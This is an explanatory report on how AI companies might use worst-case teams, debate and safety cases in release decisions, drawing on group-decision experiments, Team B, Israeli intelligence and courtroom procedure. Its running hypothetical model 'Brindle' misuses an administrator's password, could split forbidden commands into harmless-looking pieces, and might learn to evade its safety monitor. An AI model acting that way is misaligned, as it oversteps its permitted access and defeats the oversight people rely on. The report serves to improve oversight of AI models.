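Two experiments compared real and assigned dissent directly. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, a sample more like a release committee than most. Groups of three either agreed at the start or included a dissenting minority, and some used a devil's advocate. The researchers tested whether the groups sought out information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement prevented this bias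 better than devil's advocacy did, partly because of how confident the groups were.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to put more money into a failing course of action. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. The tendency was weaker in groups that used a devil's advocate and whose members had also started with different preferences. On this evidence, an assigned objector works best as a supplement to real disagreement, but organisations usually appoint one when nobody disagrees.

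The two sets of findings are compatible. Assigned objectors seem to improve decisions compared with no organised objection, and sincere dissenters seem to do more than assigned ones to improve how people think and search. Nemeth's bolstering result is the main evidence that an assigned objector can do harm, but it comes from one experiment and concerns people's thoughts. It is a reason to check for the effect in release committees, but not a strong enough reason to abandon worst-case teams.

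### Objections from a language model

A language model can object without risking its standing among colleagues, and some researchers hoped it would avoid the weaknesses of a human devil's advocate. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a separate prediction program. The researchers had trained the program on biased data, so it made poor predictions for Black defendants with few previous offences.

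A chatbot built on GPT-3.5 objected to either the program's advice or the majority's first opinion. It either objected once at the start or kept responding throughout the discussion. Of these four versions, only the chatbot that kept arguing against the program's advice made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an objector. That result only just passed the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.047), which is weak support from a test of four versions. The improvement came mainly on the familiar kinds of case, not on the defendants for whom the program was least reliable. The chatbot had the program's recommendations but no information about how the researchers had trained the program, so it had little basis for predicting where the advice was likely to fail.

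The groups with the most successful chatbot rated their own performance lowest, and they valued their teammates' information less than groups without a chatbot did. So a company shouldn't judge a worst-case team by whether executives found its review helpful. Participants also noticed when a chatbot repeated itself.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a much larger effect with a newer model, GPT-5. They gave 138 groups of three people a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. Of the 46 groups without the model's help, 15 (32.6%) agreed on the best candidate, compared with 52 of the 92 groups (56.5%) that had it. The model wasn't given the correct answer, so it can't simply have passed it on to the groups.

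The experiment doesn't show that the devil's advocate caused this improvement. After each message, the model could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or challenge an emerging consensus. These interventions weren't tested separately, and several details suggest that the summaries may have mattered more. Nearly everyone who had help saw a summary. In half of the groups with help, the model messaged members privately, and 56% of participants saw a devil's advocate message. In the other half, it addressed the whole group, and 76% saw one. Yet 26 of 46 groups succeeded in each half. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so anything that helped members agree would raise the score. Groups with help also sent almost 60% more messages expressing agreement, which isn't an obvious effect of a devil's advocate.

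A devil's advocate also had less to do in this task than they would in many real decisions. Each participant's information pointed to a different candidate, so the groups began with the kind of disagreement that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found helpful. A harder test would start with three people who all favour the same wrong candidate.

A language model could also pass on objections from people who are afraid to make them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. When the model made its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. When it also reworded the junior's private objections and posted them as its own, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied,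 even though the seniors couldn't tell whose objections they were. A company that wants to hear from a worried junior engineer probably can't rely on an anonymous channel alone.

### Team B and the Soviet threat

Laboratory groups disband after an hour, and nobody acts on their decisions. In 1976 the United States government tried something similar with real consequences. Each year the CIA led the drafting of an official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The president's panel of outside intelligence advisers thought recent estimates understated the threat, and wanted outsiders to produce a rival estimate from the same secret information. William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted the idea in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it the following year.

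Three outside panels studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives respectively. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency. Team B acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately picked people known for a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the official one, and had asked them whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates indicated.

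Team B was told to argue the worst case, but unlike the usual devil's advocates, its members believed what they argued. Judging by Nemeth's experiments, that should have made them better at stimulating thought, but it didn't make them accurate.

Team B argued that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It also made claims that could later be checked, such as its prediction that the Soviet Union would have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. In 1993, the arms control scholar Anne Hessing Cahn wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the real number was 235. Team B also looked for signs that the Soviet navy could detect submarines by means other than sound. It found no deployed system, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one that American intelligence had missed. Finding nothing should have made such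 a system seem a little less likely. If a team is alarmed whether or not it finds evidence, it will reach the same conclusion either way, so its conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Pipes defended the exercise in *Commentary* in 1986, arguing that Team B's subject was Soviet intentions, and that the CIA had assumed without good reason that Soviet generals shared the American belief that nobody could win a nuclear war. This is a serious argument, because Soviet military writing did discuss fighting and winning such a war, and Warsaw Pact plans revealed after the Cold War included using nuclear weapons early. The CIA's record was also imperfect, since official estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. But being right about doctrine would not make Team B's bomber forecast accurate, and a government needs to know how many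 bombers to expect when deciding what to spend on air defence.

The earlier underestimates help explain why the advisers wanted a team that leaned towards alarm. By 1976, however, the official estimates seem to have been too high. According to Cahn, a 1989 internal CIA review concluded that the agency had substantially overestimated the Soviet threat every year from 1974 to 1986. Team B can't have caused all of these overestimates, since they began before it existed, but a team chosen to be more pessimistic was never likely to correct them. Anyone who appoints only a worst-case team is betting that the existing estimate is too optimistic. That is a reasonable bet when the estimate comes from a company that wants to sell the model, but much less so when it comes from independent testers.

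The official estimate of December 1976 was gloomier than its predecessors. How much of this was due to Team B is disputed, because new intelligence about Soviet forces also supported a gloomier view. If the CIA's analysts did move towards Team B to avoid a fight, readers of the official estimate received some of Team B's slant without being told, and could not tell how much of the gloom came from evidence and how much from the choice of panel members.

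The Team B exercise turned the CIA's analysts into "Team A". Their job was to give their best judgement, but they ended up defending one side of a debate, often as junior staff facing famous veterans. The advisers who heard both sides had themselves asked for a Team B. A 1978 Senate committee review criticised the organisers for choosing Team B's members from only one part of the range of expert opinion.

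Team B usefully challenged an assumption about Soviet thinking that the official analysts may have accepted too readily, but its numbers were unreliable. A neutral estimator could have taken the challenge seriously without using the numbers. That would have required someone to go through Team B's claims one by one and say publicly which had changed the official estimate and why.

### Israel's permanent objectors

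Israel's military intelligence service adopted devil's advocacy after underestimating the risk of war in 1973. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft or missiles to counter Israel's air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They kept rating war unlikely almost until both countries attacked on October 6. After an official inquiry, the service set up a small department to argue against the service's conclusions. Israelis often call it *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

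Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, described the department in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Its staff are experienced officers whom other analysts respect. They criticise the research division's work and write papers arguing for different conclusions. They also examine sudden changes for the worse that the rest of the defence establishment considers unlikely. Their papers go directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision makers, so the analysts they criticise can't block the papers.

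This arrangement avoids several of Team B's problems. The department is permanent, so nobody picks its members to win one argument. It can criticize an estimate for overstating a threat as well as for understating it. The research division still writes the official estimate, and readers receive the objection as a separate paper from a department whose role they know.

Even so, the department didn't prevent the failure of October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza. Israeli intelligence was again relying on a reassuring assumption, this time that Hamas did not want a major war. According to Israeli press reports, the department's head had questioned this assumption in papers circulated in the preceding weeks. If those reports are right, the department did its job but didn't persuade its readers. One possible reason is that readers get used to objections from people who are paid to object.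 Another is that a general who reads that the official view may be wrong still doesn't know what to do next, unless the paper also describes what evidence would settle the matter.

The department's failure shows that objectors with experience, independence and direct access to the top can still fail to change the official view. Keeping a slanted assessment separate from the official estimate keeps the slant out of the estimate, but also makes the assessment easier to ignore. One failure in fifty years can't show that the department is useless, and its successes would be hard to see. If it talked the research division out of a bad estimate in 1995, for example, that year would have looked ordinary.

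### From small groups to expert reviews

Unlike a laboratory devil's advocate, a worst-case team at an AI company can find new evidence, and this is the most important difference between them. In Nemeth's experiments, the objectors read from scripts so that they would add nothing except their role. The team examining Brindle obtained a log of the model using an administrator's password. These experiments provide no evidence that people will dismiss a log because of who found it, although researchers would have to test that too. The findings about sincerity apply more directly to the team's arguments, such as the claim that Brindle could learn to split a forbidden command into harmless-looking pieces.

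Review teams also work much longer than laboratory groups, whose discussions often last less than half an hour. A team may spend weeks on a model and then answer questions from people who know it well. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth, who is otherwise critical of assigned dissent, says that spending several days writing out why a decision is wrong, and then defending that case under questioning, comes close to authentic dissent. This is a judgement, not an experimental result, and the benefit Nemeth describes is to the writers' own thinking. It would suggest having an executive who favours release write part of the case against it, instead of leaving all of it to the team.

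Expertise could make assigned objectors more or less useful. Specialists should be better at telling a strong objection from a weak one, but they are also better at thinking of replies, which is what Nemeth's participants did when they faced a devil's advocate. Unlike strangers who meet once over chat, specialists also have careers and friendships at stake. De Dreu and Weingart warn that the benefits of disagreement quickly break down as conflict intensifies. Because release decisions produce little feedback, a company can't easily find out whether its objectors are helping.

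Evidence from real organisations is limited. Collins's *Improving deliberation* finds some support for red teams in areas such as mock trials and war games, but little general evidence that they improve group decisions. Mock trials, however, have a judge and rules of procedure, which most companies lack.

The laboratory work suggests one simple precaution. Before anyone reads the worst-case report, each person involved in the decision could privately write down how likely they think a serious flaw is, and why. If the answers range from 2% to 40%, the company has real disagreement, and the person who wrote 40% should probably speak before the assigned objectors do. If everyone writes 2%, the group may be right, or it may be like the 28 groups whose members all began by favouring the same wrong pilot. The company could then look for a qualified person who honestly thinks the model is dangerous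 and ask them to make the case. If a serious search finds no one, that is weak evidence that the model is safe, provided the company also looked beyond its own employees.

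## How courts use one-sided presentations

When a defence lawyer tells a jury that the prosecution's case is weak, the jurors know that the lawyer would probably say much the same for a guilty client. Courts in the English-speaking world can still use such speeches to help decide who goes to prison because they have rules for handling them. An AI company's release review lacks most of those rules.

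In adversarial procedure, each side finds and presents its own evidence while a judge or jury mostly listens. Much of continental Europe uses inquisitorial procedure, in which a judge leads the questioning. The legal scholar Damaska (1975) compared how the two systems treat a witness in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. Under inquisitorial procedure, the witness belongs to the court. The judge, who has read a file on the case, asks the witness to tell the story freely and then asks questions, leaving "only a few informational crumbs" for the lawyers. Under adversarial procedure, one side's lawyer prepares the witness and draws out the parts of the story that help that side, and then the opposing lawyer attacks it.

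Damaska thought that judge-led and adversarial trials both distort the truth. A judge who has read the file forms a theory early and may be more receptive to testimony that fits it, whereas jurors who hear rival accounts can suspend judgement for longer. But jurors may never hear a fact that suits neither side. Preparing a witness can also alter what they remember, and a skilled cross-examiner can make a reliable witness look doubtful.

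Five features of adversarial procedure make its partisan input usable:

- The judge and jurors have no stake in the result.
- Each side can get at much of the other's evidence. American prosecutors, for example, must hand over important evidence that helps the defendant.
- Each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses, so a witness who leaves something out may have to explain why.
- Rules of admissibility keep out some evidence that jurors might overvalue, such as second-hand statements from people whom nobody can question.
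- The law fixes the burden of proof (which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter) and the standard of proof (how sure the court must be) before anyone sees the evidence.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) built an economic model in which hiring one fair-minded person to investigate both sides works badly if that person's pay depends on the decision.

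Suppose Brindle is already in a limited trial. The company can offer it to everyone, withdraw it or continue the trial. There may be one strong fact in favour of wider release and another in favour of withdrawal. If both turn up, they cancel out, and the trial should continue. Searching for either fact takes one unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The company can't see how hard anyone searches, so it can only tie pay to its own decision.

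The company should pay the investigator a bonus only when the decision changes, because the trial also continues if the investigator does nothing. An investigator who looks for one of the facts has a 40% chance of a bonus. Looking for both raises the chance only to 48%, because 16% of the time the investigator finds both, which leaves the decision unchanged and earns no bonus. To make the extra search worthwhile, the bonus must be at least 12.5 units (1 ÷ 0.08), so the company expects to pay at least 6 units for 2 units of work. If each search succeeded half the time, the extra search would not raise the chance of a bonus at all, and no bonus would be large enough. An investigator who found both facts would also be tempted to hide one to get the bonus.

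Now suppose the company hires two advocates and pays one a bonus only if it withdraws Brindle and the other a bonus only if it releases Brindle widely. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time, by finding a fact when the opponent doesn't, and one who doesn't search never wins. A bonus of about 4.2 units is enough to make each of them search, and the company can expect to pay 2 units in total, exactly the cost of the work. Advocates work more cheaply here because their own searches can't cancel their bonuses.

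The result assumes that nobody can forge a fact, that the decision maker weighs the facts correctly, and that pay can't depend on what people find. In this model, a company that could pay for each verified finding would get a full search from a single investigator. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, allows pay to depend on the information provided and still concludes that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

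AI companies can check many findings, such as the log of Brindle using the administrator's password, so they could reward people for verified findings on either side. But promotions and influence may still go to whoever wins the argument. The model also doesn't support appointing only one advocate, since nobody would then have a reason to search for facts on the other side.

### What the judge needs to know

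As the earlier discussion of disclosure showed, many readers forget to allow for what a partisan has left out. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model jurors who start out prejudiced and treat selected evidence as if it were a random sample. These jurors still reach the decision that full information would support, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

Helpful evidence is easier to find for the side that most of the facts support. Suppose three-quarters of the facts about Brindle's monitor favour the developer. The developer must examine an average of 1⅓ facts to find a helpful one, while the worst-case team must examine four. If both have the same amount to gain, and each stops when finding another helpful fact is no longer worth the effort, the developer will present three times as many facts as the team. Jurors who naively count the facts on each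 side will then get the right proportion. Their prejudice doesn't distort the result, because the side they already favour has less reason to keep searching.

Unequal resources make one-sided presentations less reliable. If the developer can examine facts at a third of the worst-case team's cost, it can produce as many helpful facts as the team even when only a quarter of the facts favor it. Demougin and Deffains make a similar criticism of adversarial trials in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, where a party's wealth limits how much it can investigate. A worst-case team of four facing a development group of four hundred has the same problem.

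Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears two parties with one who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as they are. The adversarial procedure did better because the arbitrator could place the burden of proof effectively when neither side produced decisive evidence.

Suppose Brindle is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The developer has a 90% chance of holding proof of whichever is true, the team has a 10% chance, and each shows only proof that helps its side. A neutral investigator who has a 50% chance of finding proof, and otherwise guesses, will be right 75% of the time. If the deciders instead hear from the two parties and withhold Brindle when neither shows proof, they will be right 95% of the time, because they go wrong only when Brindle is safe and the developer can't prove it. If they release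 it when neither shows proof, they will be right only 55% of the time. If each party had a 50% chance of holding proof, the deciders would be right 75% of the time under either rule, the same as the neutral investigator. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the party more likely to have the proof, which is usually the developer.

*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) uses laboratory data to study cases where the proceedings fail to bring out the decisive facts. In a related experiment published the same year, Block, Parker and two colleagues found that neutral questioning revealed hidden facts better when only one party knew them, while adversarial questioning did better when the opponent had some hint of them. This is a good reason to give a worst-case team access to the developer's records.

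Even with good access, two partisans may produce a poor estimate. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models a court that relies on the most favourable evidence from each side and compares it with a neutral inquiry that averages a sample. Neither is always better, because the most extreme results are informative when all results must fall within known limits but misleading when one freak result can land far from the rest. Tests of AI models can produce freak results, so a neutral estimate of how often Brindle misuses a password will usually be more useful than the midpoint between two partisan estimates.

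### Law students as advocates

In the 1970s, psychologists began to test adversarial procedure in the laboratory. In a 1972 experiment by Thibaut, Walker and Lind, which Damaska describes in detail, college students judged whether a man in a tavern fight had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard 50 factual statements, half of them favourable to the man. Either two people presented the opposing halves or one person presented everything. Students whom the researchers had led to expect guilt were more likely to find the man guilty when one person presented everything, and the difference was largest when they had heard only the damaging half. Among the other students, the method of presentation made no significant difference.

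Damaska objected that the students heard statements they had no reason to doubt, which is more like listening to closing speeches than weighing evidence. The case also had no correct answer, so the students who followed their prejudice were not necessarily wrong. The experiment therefore shows that two presenters can weaken a prejudice, but not that they make verdicts more accurate.

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers instead of the judges. In their experiment, 104 first-year law students bought facts about a similar fight, each costing more than the last, and chose which ones to pass on to a judge. Half the students worked for one of the parties and believed they would earn more if that party won. The others had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also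 controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought were favourable.

Advocates searched harder than neutral students only when the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts were favourable, advocates bought an average of 26 facts, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups didn't differ significantly. This gives only limited support to the idea that partisans search harder. It also isn't a direct test of *Advocates*, because the neutral students' pay didn't depend on the verdict.

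The researchers then matched the students in pairs and looked at everything each pair gave the judge:

| Share of discovered facts that favoured one party | Share presented by two neutral students | Share presented by that party's advocate and a neutral student | Share presented by two opposing advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

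Two opposing advocates gave the judge a balanced picture when the facts were balanced, but made the case look closer than it was when the facts were lopsided. That helps if the early evidence was lopsided by chance, but it hides the strength of a case that really is strong. An advocate paired with a neutral student always tilted the evidence towards the advocate's side, by about ten percentage points.

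A release committee that receives a developer's safety case and a neutral estimate, with nobody arguing against release, is in the same position. If the committee adds up the points in both documents, it will probably be too optimistic. Pairing a worst-case team with a neutral estimate would bias the total toward pessimism. But the experiment measured only what reached the judge, and a judge who knew which student was the advocate could have corrected for the bias.

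### Experts who take a side

Lawyers are supposed to be partisan, but expert witnesses are supposed to give their honest opinion whoever hires them. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. The researchers deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored four files and met a real attorney, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

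Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. Not every expert showed the bias, and probably few if any intended it. "Most people in this line of work really do try to be objective," Murrie said in Medical Xpress' *Bias in the courtroom* (2013).

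The effect was stronger on a psychopathy scale that requires clinical judgement than on a more standardised measure of the risk of reoffending. But experts can slant even a standardised score when they report it. In *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, Chevalier and colleagues found that evaluators for the defence favoured five-year reoffending rates and statements of uncertainty, while evaluators for the prosecution favoured ten-year rates and comparisons with high-risk groups. These evaluators may have differed before anyone hired them, so this finding is weaker evidence about the effect of being hired than Murrie's experiment. Still, the two sides in the Brindle case could slant the rate of password misuse in the same way. At a million tasks a day, the developer could report it as "0.3% of tasks" and the worst-case team as "3,000 cases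 a day".

Playing a role can also change what people believe. In *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), the legal scholar Simon argues that playing a role skews how people in the legal system interpret evidence and judge their own case. This complicates the distinction between assigned and authentic dissent. Members of a worst-case team who spend three months arguing that Brindle is dangerous may come to believe it, but their belief would be weaker evidence of danger than that of an engineer who reached the same view without an assignment.

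Training experts to consider both sides has had disappointing results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's testimony for the defence, the court or a lawyer supporting the prosecution. Half had to fill in a matrix comparing each piece of evidence with each possible explanation. Who hired them didn't significantly affect how credible they rated the testimony, but it did affect which evidence they emphasised. The matrix made no significant difference to either the ratings or the emphasis.

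A judge can also appoint an expert who is independent of both sides, which is routine in much of continental Europe but uncommon in the United States. Jurors may defer to that expert instead of thinking through the dispute themselves. If specialists disagree, the appointed expert also presents one school's opinion as if it were neutral.

The other remedy, which Australian courts helped popularise, is to have the experts testify together. They usually meet beforehand to list where they agree and disagree, then answer questions side by side. This makes it harder to exaggerate, because another expert can object at once. But the parties still choose the experts, and a confident speaker may persuade the court more than a careful one. There is little evidence that joint testimony reduces bias. On her website's *Expert Evidence* page, the psychologist Margaret Kovera describes three studies of it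 but says that analysis of the data is still under way.

### One AI advocate or two

AI researchers have run cleaner comparisons of one advocate with two, because they can assign a language model to either side of a question with a known answer. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. In a *consultancy*, one model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 that found judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters. In consultancies with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

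Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single advocate. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single advocate slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. Although that average changed little, single advocates often swayed judges, both toward the truth and away from it. Judges who started out wrong ended up right 75% of the time when the advocate argued for the truth, but judges who started out right stayed right only 49% of the time when the advocate argued for the false answer. Judges couldn't reliably tell whether the advocate's side was correct.

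Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested newer models on unfamiliar questions about science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single advocate left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The support for debate is weaker than these figures suggest, because the debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give and finished only about nine points ahead of the other group. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size in groups that small.

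When Carro and colleagues combined judges' individual answers after a debate and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A release committee that collects private judgements at the start could therefore collect them again after hearing both sides, before any discussion.

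A critic may not need an assigned side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model solve programming and logic problems and another decide freely whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the three combinations where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but an executive could similarly note that "the red team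 has concerns" without opening the log.

These experiments used questions with known answers, while a release decision often concerns harm that hasn't happened yet. The methods are also still largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production to oversee its models.

### How far a company review resembles a court

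A company's internal review differs from a court most in who judges. The executives who decide whether to release Brindle work for the company that will sell it. They have also spent months reading the developer's plans and progress reports, so they resemble the judge Damaska describes, who has the case file and forms a theory early, but they lack that judge's independence.

A company could give its worst-case team better access to evidence than opposing lawyers get in court. Lawyers fight over documents, whereas a team inside the company can read the code, question the engineers and run the model. But the team has this access only while management allows it. Many reviews also have no one arguing against release, since few AI companies have told a team to do so.

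Release decisions also often lack cross-examination, although it would take little time. Executives may receive a safety case and a worst-case report as separate documents, without the developer and the worst-case team ever having to answer each other. If the two sides questioned each other for an hour, the executives might learn that the monitor's 97% success rate came from crude test commands, and that the worst-case team needed 400 attempts to produce its most alarming result.

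Companies need rules of admissibility less than courts do. Those rules partly protect jurors, who have no training and can't investigate for themselves, while a company can ask a specialist to repeat a suspicious test. A company could get most of the rules' benefit by refusing any finding submitted without a record of the attempts that produced it.

Companies have made the most progress on the burden and standard of proof, because their published policies set capability thresholds in advance. But those thresholds don't specify how sure executives must be that the safeguards work, or what happens if they can't tell. Anthropic's recommendation that developers "make a strong argument" for safety at least puts the burden on the party that knows most. Unlike a defendant, who can't change the standard of proof during a trial, a company can also rewrite its own policy, as OpenAI was doing in August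 2026.

A company also has options that a criminal court lacks. A jury can't rerun the crime, and it normally has to choose between guilty and not guilty. The people deciding about Brindle can order another thousand test runs, release it to ten customers, or withdraw it next month. When a test can settle a disagreement, they should run the test instead of having two sides argue it. Court-like procedure is more useful for questions that no available test can settle, such as whether Brindle might learn to evade its monitor.

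## How safety cases are built and attacked

People who dispute a developer's claim that a model is safe often accept the test results but disagree about what those results imply. Because a safety case sets out its reasoning in steps, a critic can say which step fails. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction in the British nuclear industry to 1965, and other industries, such as aerospace and car making, have since adopted it.

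### From claims to evidence

A common way of writing safety cases uses three components. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings, evidence is the data, and arguments are the inferences that connect them. The author starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones, or swaps it for a similar claim that is easier to test, until every remaining claim rests directly on evidence. Part of the case for Brindle might look like this:

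- Main claim: Brindle's misuse of passwords will not seriously harm customers.
  - Claim A: At a million tasks a day, no more than 300 acts of misuse get past the monitor.
    - Evidence: Without the monitor, Brindle misused passwords in 0.3% of test tasks. The monitor stopped 97 of 100 planted commands.
  - Claim B: Human reviewers can find and reverse 300 acts of misuse a day, each within 24 hours.
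    - Evidence: In a week-long drill, they found and reversed all 300 that the developer planted each day.
  - Side-claim: Misuse that someone reverses within 24 hours does no serious harm.

The limit in claim A leaves some margin above the earlier estimate of 90 missed acts a day. The side-claim is an assumption that the main claim needs even if A and B are both true. It is also the weakest part of this case, because copying a hospital's records could take seconds and nobody can reverse a leak. If the developer had left it out, a reader might have checked the monitor and the drill without thinking about leaks.

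*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar example, in which a hypothetical developer argues that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument depends on a side-claim that each stage of the response starts as soon as the previous one ends. The developer also cites a successful test of its emergency procedure, but the test supports the argument only if executives would follow the procedure when shutting down the model would cost them money.

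### A form that invites confirmation

People who write a safety case know the conclusion before they start. An engineer who needs evidence that a monitor works will naturally think of tests it would pass. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for this, arguing that people who set out to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She proposes having people try to show that the system is unsafe.

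The standard example of a safety case going wrong is that of the Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had recently produced a safety case for the aircraft, which *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The inquiry found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

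*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) also reports that 40% of the risks in the Nimrod's safety case had not been closed off or properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also complained that military safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", which argued that equipment was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe.

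This supports Leveson's criticism but isn't a clean test of it. Haddon-Cave also blamed poor design, budget cuts and the decision to outsource the work, and a contractor who argued carelessly for safety might have been just as careless when looking for danger. Selection also skews the evidence, because a crash leads to a public inquiry, while a safety case that prompts someone to fix a fuel pipe attracts little attention.

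Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. The inquiry recommended keeping them but having the armed forces and their regulator write them, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It also recommended renaming them "risk cases" to make clear that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The British safety specialists John McDermid and Tim Kelly held that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they aren't. Kelly also warned that organisations too often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skills to challenge it.

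British authorities kept safety cases and added warnings. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod inquiry, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation lists the inquiry's criticisms in an appendix to its own guide. These defenders seem to accept much of Leveson's diagnosis, but they disagree with her about whether the method can be repaired.

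Feakins and colleagues object to an influential AI paper that briefly suggested reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases. They say the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The objection seems weak, because Haddon-Cave meant his risk case to replace the safety case. The ministry's rejection is therefore little evidence of whether executives would benefit from reading an argument for safety and an argument for danger together.

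### Defeaters, counter-cases and Assurance 2.0

A critic can attack a safety case in three ways, and each calls for a different reply. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts a claim, for example with a log showing that 500 acts of misuse got past Brindle's monitor in one day. An *undermining* defeater challenges the quality of the evidence, for example because the test software may have counted a crash as a successful stop. With an *undercutting* defeater, the critic accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim, as in the earlier objection that Brindle's own commands may be subtler than the planted ones. Undercutting defeaters are probably the easiest to overlook, because the evidence itself is true.

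Executives can't tell from a list of defeaters whether any of them matters. A counter-case goes further by giving a structured argument for the opposite conclusion, with its own claims and evidence. Someone writing one about Brindle would have to connect the subtle commands, the missed acts and the stolen records into an argument against release, which the developer could then attack.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, builds this opposition into the safety case. The people writing the case first make the positive argument, in which every step must be logically valid once the evidence is judged strong enough. They and their critics then search for defeaters and try to resolve them. They list any minor doubts that remain as residual doubts, and someone has to assess and accept the risk from each. The goal is to leave no credible doubt that could change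 the decision.

The method also measures how much the evidence changed people's confidence, which is easy to confuse with their final confidence. If engineers were 95% sure that the monitor worked and a test made them 96% sure, the test contributed very little. A test that raised their confidence from 50% to 90% would contribute far more, even though they would end up less sure. New evidence is most valuable when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Another 100 planted commands of the same kind would add little, but 100 commands that Brindle wrote itself could add a lot.

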